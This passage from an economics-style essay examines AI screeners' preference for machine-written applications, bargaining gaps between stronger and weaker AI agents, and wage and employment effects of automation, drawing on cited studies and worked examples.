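Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but a general preference for machine-written text would produce the same result, because the only machine-written summary in each pair was the model's own. Their comparisons between models help separate the two explanations. GPT-4o picked DeepSeek's summaries over its own by 39 points. DeepSeek picked its own over GPT-4o's by 28 points and over Llama's by 69, but adjusting for text features cut these gaps to 12 and 15.5 points. Most of the bias against human summaries therefore looks like a shared preference for machine-written text, which Žatuchin also found in the product and abstract data.

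### Two simple countermeasures

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the bias. In the first, they instructed the screening model not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the second, they took a majority vote among the screening model and two small Llama models that had shown little or no bias. The table shows the gap in points after adjusting for text features.

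| Screening model | No countermeasure | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction worked well on only one of the three models. The vote cut the gap by 60% to 71%, but part of that may come from adding noise. If the two small models chose at random, the panel's choice would match the screening model's 75% of the time, because it would differ only when both small models voted the other way. That alone would cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 41. Random votes would also halve the screener's ability to tell a good summary from a bad one, and Xu and colleagues report only how the bias changed. An employer that tries the vote should check that the panel still picks the better applicant when one is clearly better.

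Even after the vote, GPT-4o's panel would pick the machine-written summary in 65% of pairs.

### Biased screening moves jobs between people

To estimate how the preference would affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds in each. In every round, the screening model shortlisted four of ten résumés. Five candidates each had two résumés in the pool, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the screening model. An impartial screener would shortlist two of each kind on average.

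On average across three screening models, the résumés with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human summaries, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in sales and accounting and narrowest in fields like agriculture and the automobile trade. With a 60% gap, résumés with AI summaries would take about 2.5 of the four shortlist places and those with human summaries about 1.5. Xu and colleagues sometimes use "more likely" to mean a difference in percentage points, so the real gap could be wider.

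All four places still go to people. An unassisted applicant loses a place to an applicant with a writing tool, not to AI labor.

An invented example shows how AI-favoring bias differs from labor substitution when both happen at once. A publisher used to hire 52 writers a year. Its applicants are equally qualified, and half of them use AI for their résumés. The publisher then gives half of the writing to a language model and starts screening applicants with a model that makes those who used AI 1.6 times as likely to be hired as those who didn't.

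| Situation | Unassisted applicants hired | AI-assisted applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 26 | 26 |
| Half the jobs gone, impartial screener | 13 | 13 |
| Half the jobs gone, biased screener | 10 | 16 |

Substitution removes 26 jobs, and the bias moves 3 of the remaining ones from unassisted applicants to AI-assisted applicants. The AI-assisted applicants still end up with 10 fewer jobs than before. Correcting the screener would return 3 jobs to the unassisted applicants but wouldn't change the total number of jobs applicants get.

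The publisher can tell the two causes apart from its own records, because substitution changes the number of openings for the same amount of output, while bias affects who fills them.

### When every applicant uses AI

If nearly everyone applies with AI help, the choice of tool can still matter. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the letters from 1 to 10, with and without the candidate's CV. The other two, small models that anyone can run for free on a laptop, only wrote letters.

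When the screeners saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best-liked writer, scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidates, and those by the free Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 below it. When the screeners also saw the CV, Gemini's advantage fell to 0.12. The summaries in the résumé experiment may also have mattered so much partly because the models saw nothing else.

Small differences in score can still change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job by CV alone, then gave the stronger half letters written by Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker half letters written by DeepSeek V3.2. This was the worst pairing they found, and the choice of model pushed about 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top 25. About two more would have dropped out even if everyone had used the same model, because adding letters shifts close scores. With some screeners,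 the worst pairing displaced about 3.2 candidates.

The screeners mainly rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement. A real applicant's well-matched letter could be a sign of care or interest, but in this experiment each candidate had a letter from every model, so differences in how well a candidate's letters matched came only from the tool.

Pagan and colleagues didn't include letters written by people. They argue that unassisted applicants would do even worse, but that claim rests on earlier studies, such as those by Laurito and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. Their candidates also hadn't chosen the jobs, so real applicants may fit the jobs better, and their letters may matter less.

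Unequal AI assistance is thus a separate cause of lost deals. It can put people at a disadvantage because the screener is biased, as it does here, and correcting the screener would then remove the disadvantage. It can also do so because some tools actually help their users more than others, and that disadvantage would remain even with an impartial screener.

### Evidence from real employers

Nobody appears to have published a test of AI-favoring bias in a real employer's screening system. The field studies measure related effects, and each shows another way to mistake the cause of a lost job.

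In April 2023, the freelance marketplace Freelancer introduced a tool that wrote cover letters for its users. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5 million letters for more than 100,000 jobs in programming and internet marketing. The tool wrote or helped write 16.8% of them. They found that access to the tool made letters better tailored to the job, and they found suggestive evidence that it helped workers get callbacks. Employers could not see who had used it. If people read the letters, unassisted workers lost ground to AI-assisted ones even though no AI agent chose between them.

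When well-tailored letters are easy to produce, it can also become harder to recognize good workers. Pagan and colleagues cite research by Galdin and Silbert on the same marketplace, which found that with widespread AI use, applications no longer indicated ability, and high-ability workers were hired 19% less often as a result. A skilled copywriter could lose jobs to less skilled people this way, even if clients screened impartially and none replaced writers with AI.

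An AI screener may also reject someone for a good reason. *Better Together* (2025) reports two hiring experiments in which finalists chosen with the help of AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. This is the kind of outcome test Becker proposed, and it suggests the AI interviews supplied useful information. The experiments don't show how the system treats machine prose, because they compare two sources of information about applicants rather than two ways of writing the same application.

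An employer could test its screener by running past applications through it twice, once with the original text and once with a machine-written version that states the same facts. If an applicant's result changes, they would have gained or lost a place because of the prose. Both runs should include the full CV, since leaving it out could exaggerate the effect.

### A weaker agent gets a worse price

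*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market set up by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which AI agents did all the bargaining. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about belongings they wanted to sell, things they wanted to buy and the prices they had in mind. Each person received a $100 budget and an agent. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting their owners, who later exchanged the goods in person. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

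Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, only one of which was real. In the real version and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Because the same people offered the same goods in each version, Anthropic could compare the results the two models got.

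For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are large relative to the median price of $12, and are about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with an Opus agent also completed about two more deals each.

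The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. A market operator who waits for complaints would therefore probably miss this kind of gap.

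Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't close the gap either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they started with higher asking prices.

The price gap most likely comes from a difference in bargaining skill. Suppose Haiku negotiates the copywriter's fee and Opus negotiates a rival's. The retailer's agent could treat both sellers impartially and still pay the rival more. This would not be AI-favoring bias, since both sellers use AI, or labor substitution, since people write the copy in both cases. The copywriter would need a better agent, which she would not get from retraining or from a correction to the retailer's agent. The cost of a better agent would be an ordinary business expense, not a gate tax.

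An investigator should still rule out favoritism, because Opus agents might concede more to one another than to Haiku agents. The investigator can test this by sending a seller's agent the same scripted offers under each model's name. If the seller's agent responds the same way to both, the gap comes from what the weaker agent writes and accepts.

### Fast replies can look like bias

Agents can also favor machines by accident. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation led by Microsoft, had customers' agents look for Mexican restaurants or building contractors and deal with the businesses' agents. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

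All of the models favored the first proposal that arrived, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, though the preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, taking the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. The order of the search results affected the strongest models much less.

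When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the value customers got fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, and a seller the agent never contacts loses the deal regardless of its price or quality.

All the participants were AI agents, but their habit of accepting the first offer would also hurt a person who competes with them. If the copywriter takes a day to reply and an AI service takes a minute, an agent with this habit will nearly always hire the service, even if it has no preference between people and machines. If the retailer needed the copy that day, she would lose the job because of a real drawback of dealing with people. If the job could wait until Friday, the agent's haste would be a defect that also hurts the retailer, who would miss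 any better or cheaper offer.

The investigator should hold all the proposals until a deadline, then show them together in random order. If the copywriter's chances recover, she was losing work because she replied later than the service. Hiding the sellers' identities would not reveal this cause, because the service would still reply first.

### What people get when they bargain with AI

Two groups can do equally well among themselves without being an even match for each other. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player had colored chips and mostly didn't know how much the others valued them. Two players could both gain by swapping colors. Groups of AI agents then played from the same starting positions.

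In the medium-difficulty version, people captured 59% of the possible gains and the best language model agents captured 62%. Agents running a statistical program written for the game captured the most, up to 80%. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more than they asked for and the statistical agents asked for more than they offered.

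People never played against machines in this experiment, so the group totals can't show how a person would do against one. A person might do well against a language model that gives chips away and badly against a program that demands them. The experiment also used language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students who had just taken a negotiation course bargained with newer agents running on GPT-5. The students got 39.7% of the gains when negotiating the price of a property, but there was no significant gap when they negotiated a job offer with several terms. Part of the property result may be due to the students always being the sellers, and they had practiced for the job negotiation just beforehand. The agents appear to have been at least as skilled as the students, which is again a difference in skill rather than a bias.

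Facing an agent isn't always bad for a person. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a similar chip game in which they could use AI help or act alone on each turn. In one version, the help was an agent that made the move for them. When some players used it, counterparts who acted alone gained 21.6% more, because the agent proposed trades that were better for everyone. Such gains may not carry over to haggling over a single price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The players who acted alone had also chosen to do so, so they don't represent people who have no access to AI help.

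### A market trial with unassisted people

Project Deal gave every participant an agent, so it can't show how unassisted people would do in a market full of agents. A trial could test this by keeping Project Deal's real goods, real money and parallel markets with the same participants, and adding people who write and bargain for themselves.

The trial should include paid work as well as used belongings. Participants could sell product descriptions, for example, with buyers who state in advance what the work is worth to them and sellers who state the lowest fee they would accept. The organizers could then calculate each side's gain from a deal instead of asking whether it felt fair. They would vary one thing at a time:

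| What the organizers vary | What a difference in deals or gains would measure |
|---|---|
| Whether a person or an agent bargains, with labels hidden, prose rewritten in one style and replies delivered at fixed times | Bargaining skill |
| Whether the person has a weaker or a stronger agent | Unequal AI assistance |
| Whether the same offer carries a human or an AI label | Bias for or against machine sellers |
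| Whether the same terms appear in the person's own words or a model's | Bias for or against machine prose |
| Whether replies arrive at once or at fixed times | The advantage of speed |
| Whether AI services may sell their own copy | Labor substitution, plus any bias toward those services |

In the last comparison, people who know copywriting should rate the delivered copy without knowing who wrote it. If buyers switch to AI services whose copy is as good and cheaper, substitution explains the lost deals. If they switch when the price and quality are no better, the organizers can use the label, prose and speed results to find out why. The organizers can swap labels freely when an agent is choosing. With human buyers, they could show the true label to some and no label to others, to avoid deceiving anyone.

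They should also randomize whole markets, because one person's agent changes the deals available to everyone else, as the 21.6% gain for unassisted players suggests. Agents could make up 10% of participants in some markets, 50% in others and 90% in the rest. If unassisted people get fewer deals as that share rises, even when their offers are equally good, the market is moving toward the closed market that Laurito and colleagues describe.

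Such a trial would have to be much larger than Project Deal. Based on the margin of error in Anthropic's estimate for sellers, it would need more than one and a half times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting another gap of $2.68, and about twelve times as much for a gap of $1, which is still a twelfth of the median price. Most of the extra data should come from new participants, since repeated deals by the same person provide less evidence about how other people would fare.

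## Working out what AI competition does to wages

Suppose a market trial shows that buyers left the copywriter for an AI service because its copy was just as good and cheaper. To work out what this does to her pay, economists divide work into tasks, such as writing a product description or checking an invoice. They assume each task goes to the person or AI system that can do it at the lower cost.

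A person's cost per task is the hourly wage divided by the number of tasks that person finishes in an hour. If AI is a perfect substitute, meaning that the buyer doesn't care who did the work, a person gets the task only if:

hourly wage ≤ AI's cost per task × tasks the person does in an hour

The right-hand side caps the wage. Habit or a long contract can keep pay above the cap for a while, but the client can save money by switching.

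### The copywriter and the $5 text

Suppose the garden-supply firm used to pay the copywriter $10 for each product description. She writes four an hour, so she earned $40 an hour. The firm can now get an equally good description from a language model for $5. If she matches that price, she earns $20 an hour. If she can earn more than that elsewhere, she stops writing for the firm, and the firm uses the model instead. The cap on her price can therefore show up as lower pay or as lost orders.

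The $5 must include everything the firm spends to get a usable text. Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents for the model and $3.90 for the manager's time briefing and checking it. If 80% of attempts are usable, each usable text costs $4/0.8 = $5. Nearly all of that is the manager's time. If software could do the briefing and checking for almost nothing, a usable text would cost about 12.5 cents, and the copywriter's cap would fall to 50 cents an hour.

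If her text is worth $3 more to the firm than the model's, AI is not a perfect substitute. She can then charge up to $8 and earn up to $32 an hour.

The cap also differs from task to task. She might interview growers for the firm's newsletter, which takes her an hour and would cost $45 to do with AI, so her pay for that work is capped at $45 an hour. Other displaced copywriters can offer interviews too, and competition among them may push the pay well below the cap. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes the same effect across a whole economy, where people keep some jobs only because so many of them can do the work that wages are too low for automation to be worth the cost.

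### What AI work costs in 2026

Recent models match people in quality at some tasks. In the study by Liu and colleagues, human reviewers gave almost equal scores to research plans by 2026 models and by experts. In *PieArena*, GPT-5 agents bargained at least as well as business students.

Cost is harder to determine. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that renting an H100, a chip widely used to run AI, costs more than it did three years earlier, even though better chips have come out since. He attributes the increase to smarter models making each hour of computing more valuable.

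A higher chip price doesn't necessarily raise the cap on wages. If chip rent rises 20% but a model needs a tenth of the chip time to write a text, the computing cost per text falls by 88%. Chip prices also leave out the cost of failed attempts and human checking, which made up most of the $5 in the example. An investigator should therefore use the client's records to measure the full cost per accepted piece of work, and compare it with what people charge for work of the same quality.

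### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The cap describes one task, but automation also changes the demand for everything else people do. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describe three forces that act on the demand for labor:

- Displacement: AI takes over tasks that people did, which lowers the demand for their labor.
- Productivity: cheaper production leaves firms and customers with more money to spend, which raises the demand for work that people still do.
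- New tasks: technology creates work in which people have an advantage, which also raises the demand for labor.

The garden-supply firm bought 20 texts a month, so the copywriter loses $200 a month when it switches to AI. That is the displacement. The productivity gain depends on how much the firm saves:

| AI's cost per usable text | Copywriter's monthly loss | Firm's monthly saving |
|---|---|---|
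| $9.90 | $200 | $2 |
| $5 | $200 | $100 |
| 12.5 cents | $200 | $197.50 |

AI that is only slightly cheaper than a person is the worst kind for workers as a group, because it displaces as many of them as far cheaper AI would but frees almost no money to spend on other human work. Trammell thinks a long period with such AI is possible but unlikely, because he expects technology that can automate so many jobs to also make the economy grow fast.

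The copywriter could also brief the model and check its texts for a living. At the manager's pace, she could produce about 12 usable texts an hour. At $5 each, she would earn about $60 an hour, up from $40. But she would be doing the work of three copywriters, and if clients don't buy more texts than before, the price will fall as others take up checking.

People who moved to new tasks have often earned less than before. Imas gives the example of US telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared between 1920 and 1940. Most found other work, but at lower salaries.

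According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, automation always lowers labor's share of the value produced, while new tasks always raise it. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. Whether new tasks can keep up with AI is disputed. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs mostly recombine existing basic tasks, so if AI can do all the basic tasks, it can do the new jobs too. Writing instructions for a language model, for example, combines defining a goal, drafting, reading and judging the result.

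### How wages can fall while output grows

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can do. To model progress toward AGI, Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing they need and assume that machines take over more of them each year, moving up the ranking. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage in one limits the whole economy.

A simple case shows the mechanism. Suppose there is one unit of labor and ten units of capital, which includes machines and computers. With one of the settings that Korinek and Suh use for how strongly tasks complement one another, and with a the share of tasks that machines can do, their equations reduce to:

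output = 1 / (a²/10 + (1 − a)²)

wage = ((1 − a) × output)²

These results hold until machines can do about 91% of tasks. Beyond that point, there is more labor than the human-only tasks require, so some people do the same tasks as machines and earn the same amount, which here is 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
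| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages until it reaches about 70%, because people do the scarce tasks that all the machines depend on. After that, the displacement of workers outweighs the gains in productivity, and wages fall even though output is still growing. A long period of rising wages therefore doesn't prove that they will keep rising.

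The table holds capital fixed. More investment raises wages because it makes people scarce relative to machines, so the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulated that race in four scenarios:

- If 1% of the remaining human tasks disappear each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise roughly in line with it.
- If AI can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. Output ends up growing by 18% a year. With the study's settings, wages settle at just over a third of their starting level.
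- If AI can do everything within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

Korinek and Suh kept general technology constant in these runs. When they let AI speed up research as well, wages rose again after the collapse, because each hour of work produced more.

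Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a similar result for labor's share with a different argument. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. If only people could do some of the bottleneck work, the fixed number of workers would eventually hold back the rest of the economy, so it makes economic sense to use AI for all bottleneck work. Growth then depends on computing power, and a person's wage can't exceed the price of the computing power needed to do that person's work.

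Because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, labor's share of output goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains together would perform fewer than 10²⁸. Workers could still earn a stable wage, but wages would be a vanishing share of a much larger economy.

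Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, which seems to contradict the collapse in the simulations. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive market can't pay them less in total. But he starts from an economy with no computing power. The wage at 100% in the table is also no lower than the wage at 0%. Today's workers are somewhere in between. Machines have already made their labor more valuable, and they could lose that gain.

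### What comparative advantage protects

The best-known argument that people will keep their jobs rests on comparative advantage, the idea that everyone should do the work at which they give up the least. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion essay by the economics blogger Noah Smith, reposted in 2026, illustrates this with a doctor. An AI can provide $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment, and a human doctor only $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would lose $1,000 of value, so the human doctor gets the work even though the AI is five times better at it.

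This fits the wage cap. The AI appointment costs $2,000 because an engineering firm would pay that much for the computing power. Replacing the doctor's $200 of value would take a fifth of that computing power, worth $400, so the cap is $400 an hour and doesn't limit the doctor's pay. If computing becomes so plentiful that the best other use of the same computing power is worth only $500, the cap falls to $100 an hour. The doctor can still find work, but at half the pay or less.

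Smith replies that plentiful AI would also make society richer, which would raise the demand for AI and keep its price up. The rise in chip rents fits his view so far. Trammell points out that over a longer period, the value of a given amount of computation has halved roughly every 18 months. The doctor's pay depends on which of these trends continues.

Labor-market analysts can hold a similar view without assuming anything about AGI. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment, but expects many of the workers it affects to face falling wages and costly moves between jobs.

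### Scarce inputs can help or hurt

Smith's argument works only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Chip production may be such a limit. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. The scarcity of chips protects wages by keeping AI expensive.

Land and energy are different because both people and AI need them. Horses always had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still fell once cars made better use of the land and care that horses required. Smith accepts that AI owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food, though he expects governments to prevent it.

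Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, makes the stronger claim that this is likely in the long run. If the number of workers, counting AI ones, and the amount of capital both grow N-fold while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of:

N^(−c), where c is land's share of output

With a land share of 10%, a thousandfold expansion would cut wages in half. Technology would have to double productivity to make up for that. Barnett expects technology to offset the loss for many years, but not forever, because productivity has physical limits. In the past, wages couldn't stay below what people needed to survive, because the workforce would shrink. AI workers might need less energy than a person, which would remove that floor. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three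 chance within 100.

Korinek and Suh also ran their mildest scenario, in which people always have some tasks left, with a fixed input that accounts for 10% of output. Wages peaked after about 10 years instead of rising indefinitely. Restrepo's guarantee about total wages also fails when an input is fixed, because workers in the zone without AI would have to outbid AI firms for land and energy.

### Work that people want a person to do

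Customers may want some services because a person provides them, in which case AI is not a perfect substitute, however well it performs. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality in it. He argues that as AI makes goods cheap, people will have more to spend on such services, just as cheap food once let them spend more on other things. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Imas cites research attributing over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes.

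He also describes an experiment in which people bid on art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. This suggests that a human maker adds something buyers will pay for, though the result may not apply to work such as nursing. Fortune (2026) reports that Starbucks has reversed some of its automation and is hiring more baristas because customers valued the human details. But automation saves those customers little on a cup of coffee, and they might choose differently if the human-made cup cost five times as much.

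In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that AI will also invent new things to buy. The rich have always spent more than the poor on human performers, and people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet they still spend almost none of their income on performers. They spend it on recorded music, travel and many other goods instead. Imas replies that human services include far more than performance, and that the relational sector already employs nearly 50 million people in the US. He also accepts that labor's share may fall, and argues only that it won't reach zero.

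Restrepo suspects that AI could do even work that depends on the human touch. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless AI one that knew them perfectly and matched the best in the world. If they wouldn't, enough computing power could replace workers even in the relational sector, and the cap would apply there too. Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, could help wages keep growing even after AI can do everything.

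### Which assumptions divide the forecasts

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions about the future economy.

| Question | Wages hold up better if | Wages do worse if |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI do? | Enough essential tasks stay out of its reach | It can do every task |
| How fast does investment grow? | Capital grows faster than automation spreads | Automation spreads faster |
| What limits the supply of AI? | Inputs that only AI needs, such as chips | Inputs that people also need, such as land |
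| What do richer people buy? | More services from other people | More machine-made goods |

None of the answers involves AI-favoring bias. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, firms choose the cheapest way to do each task, there are no market imperfections, and the economy produces as much as it can, yet wages still collapse. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In its most extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower.

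People with other income don't necessarily become poorer when wages fall. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also get money from investments and other sources. They founded a company that works on automation, so they have an interest in this view. Someone with no investments, like the copywriter, would depend on government transfers.

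Bias can lower the cap further. Suppose the firm buys through an agent that treats a human text as if it cost $1.50 more than it does. To compete with the $5 AI text, the copywriter must charge $3.50, so she earns $14 an hour. That is $26 an hour less than she earned when a text sold for $10, with $20 of the loss due to labor substitution and $6 to bias. If the price of the AI text fell to $2, she would earn $8 an hour with an impartial agent and $2 with the biased one.

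## Reading the employment data for replacement and for bias

If AI caps what people can charge for a task, they either accept lower pay or lose the work. US data up to late 2026 contain little sign of lower pay, but people whose work AI could do are taking longer to find jobs. Labor substitution would cause this delay, but so could AI screeners that pass over applications people wrote themselves.

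### Slower hiring rather than faster firing

Unemployment can rise because people lose jobs faster or because they take longer to find new ones. If both rates are steady and nobody leaves the labor force, the unemployment rate settles at:

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

Here s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and f is the job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find work each month. If s is 1% and f is 25%, unemployment settles at 3.8%. It rises to 4.8% if either f falls to 20% or s rises to 1.25%, so the unemployment rate alone can't show which happened.

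In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) looked separately at how quickly people lose jobs and how quickly they find new ones. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do or help with more of their tasks. The rise was largest among young workers. People in these occupations weren't losing their jobs any faster, but they took longer to find new ones. Canada has a similar pattern, according to Bank of Canada research cited in *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026).

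Layoff counts leave out jobs that employers decided not to advertise, and they may include cuts that companies blame on AI but would have made anyway. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports a Goldman Sachs analysis that counted about 1,200 layoffs attributed to AI in October 2026 and 208,000 since May 2023, an average of roughly 5,000 a month. In August, Goldman described AI's effect on hiring as clearly visible but limited to a few industries and groups of workers. By late October, Goldman said in a memo that the effect had spread from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

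*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million estimate depends heavily on the trend line. A slowdown in growth of about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019, for any reason, would account for the whole shortfall. The report names higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

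### What "exposure" measures

Most of these studies compare occupations by exposure because they can't see which employers use AI. There are three main ways to measure it.

The most common measure of an occupation's exposure to AI starts from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this by itself and half if it would need additional software. If an occupation had ten equally important tasks, and the model could halve the time for four by itself and for two more with additional software, the occupation would score (4 + 0.5 × 2)/10 = 50%.

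Another measure compares an occupation's tasks with the capabilities that AI patents describe. It ranks programmers, financial analysts and engineers near the top and construction workers and personal care aides near the bottom.

The Anthropic Economic Index instead counts what people ask Claude to do, and separates requests in which Claude does the task for the user from those in which it helps the user do it. Its data are closer to actual use but cover only one company's customers.

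A high score on the first two measures doesn't mean that AI is replacing anyone. A copywriter whose tasks take half the time might lose her job, or she might write twice as much. None of the three measures shows whether employers in an occupation use AI to screen applicants. If office employers are more likely than building firms to screen this way, biased screening would also do the most harm in exposed occupations, and it could look like substitution in a study that sorts people by exposure.

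### Young workers in the payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms and sorted their occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed groups therefore fell about 19% relative to the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). As of July 2025, the relative decline was 15%.

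Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs any faster than other young workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Claude data to compare kinds of AI use. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task for the user, but showed no such pattern where Claude mostly helped the user do it. This fits labor substitution better than a general slump in office work.

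Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs. Employers may be reluctant to cut pay, or the adjustment may show up in bonuses and shares, which the records leave out.

### Interest rates, sector slumps and schooling

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the rate increases explain the payroll results better than AI does. They are economists at Google, which sells AI, and were responding to the study's 2025 version.

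When borrowing becomes expensive, firms that depend on investment hire less. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. A slump in those sectors would therefore look like an AI effect even if no firm in them used AI. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022. Nearly half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before a business version of ChatGPT existed.

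Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that a narrow age band exaggerates any hiring slowdown. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. A hiring freeze unrelated to age would therefore seem to affect only the youngest workers.

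Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since tested several of these explanations. For firms with records since 2018, the table shows how much more young people's employment fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| What the estimate accounts for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
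| All three | 8 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference, but the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss what happened to office work. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is more persuasive evidence. Leaving out technology firms also changed little. The aging effect probably doesn't fully explain the gap either, since a similar one appeared in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work younger.

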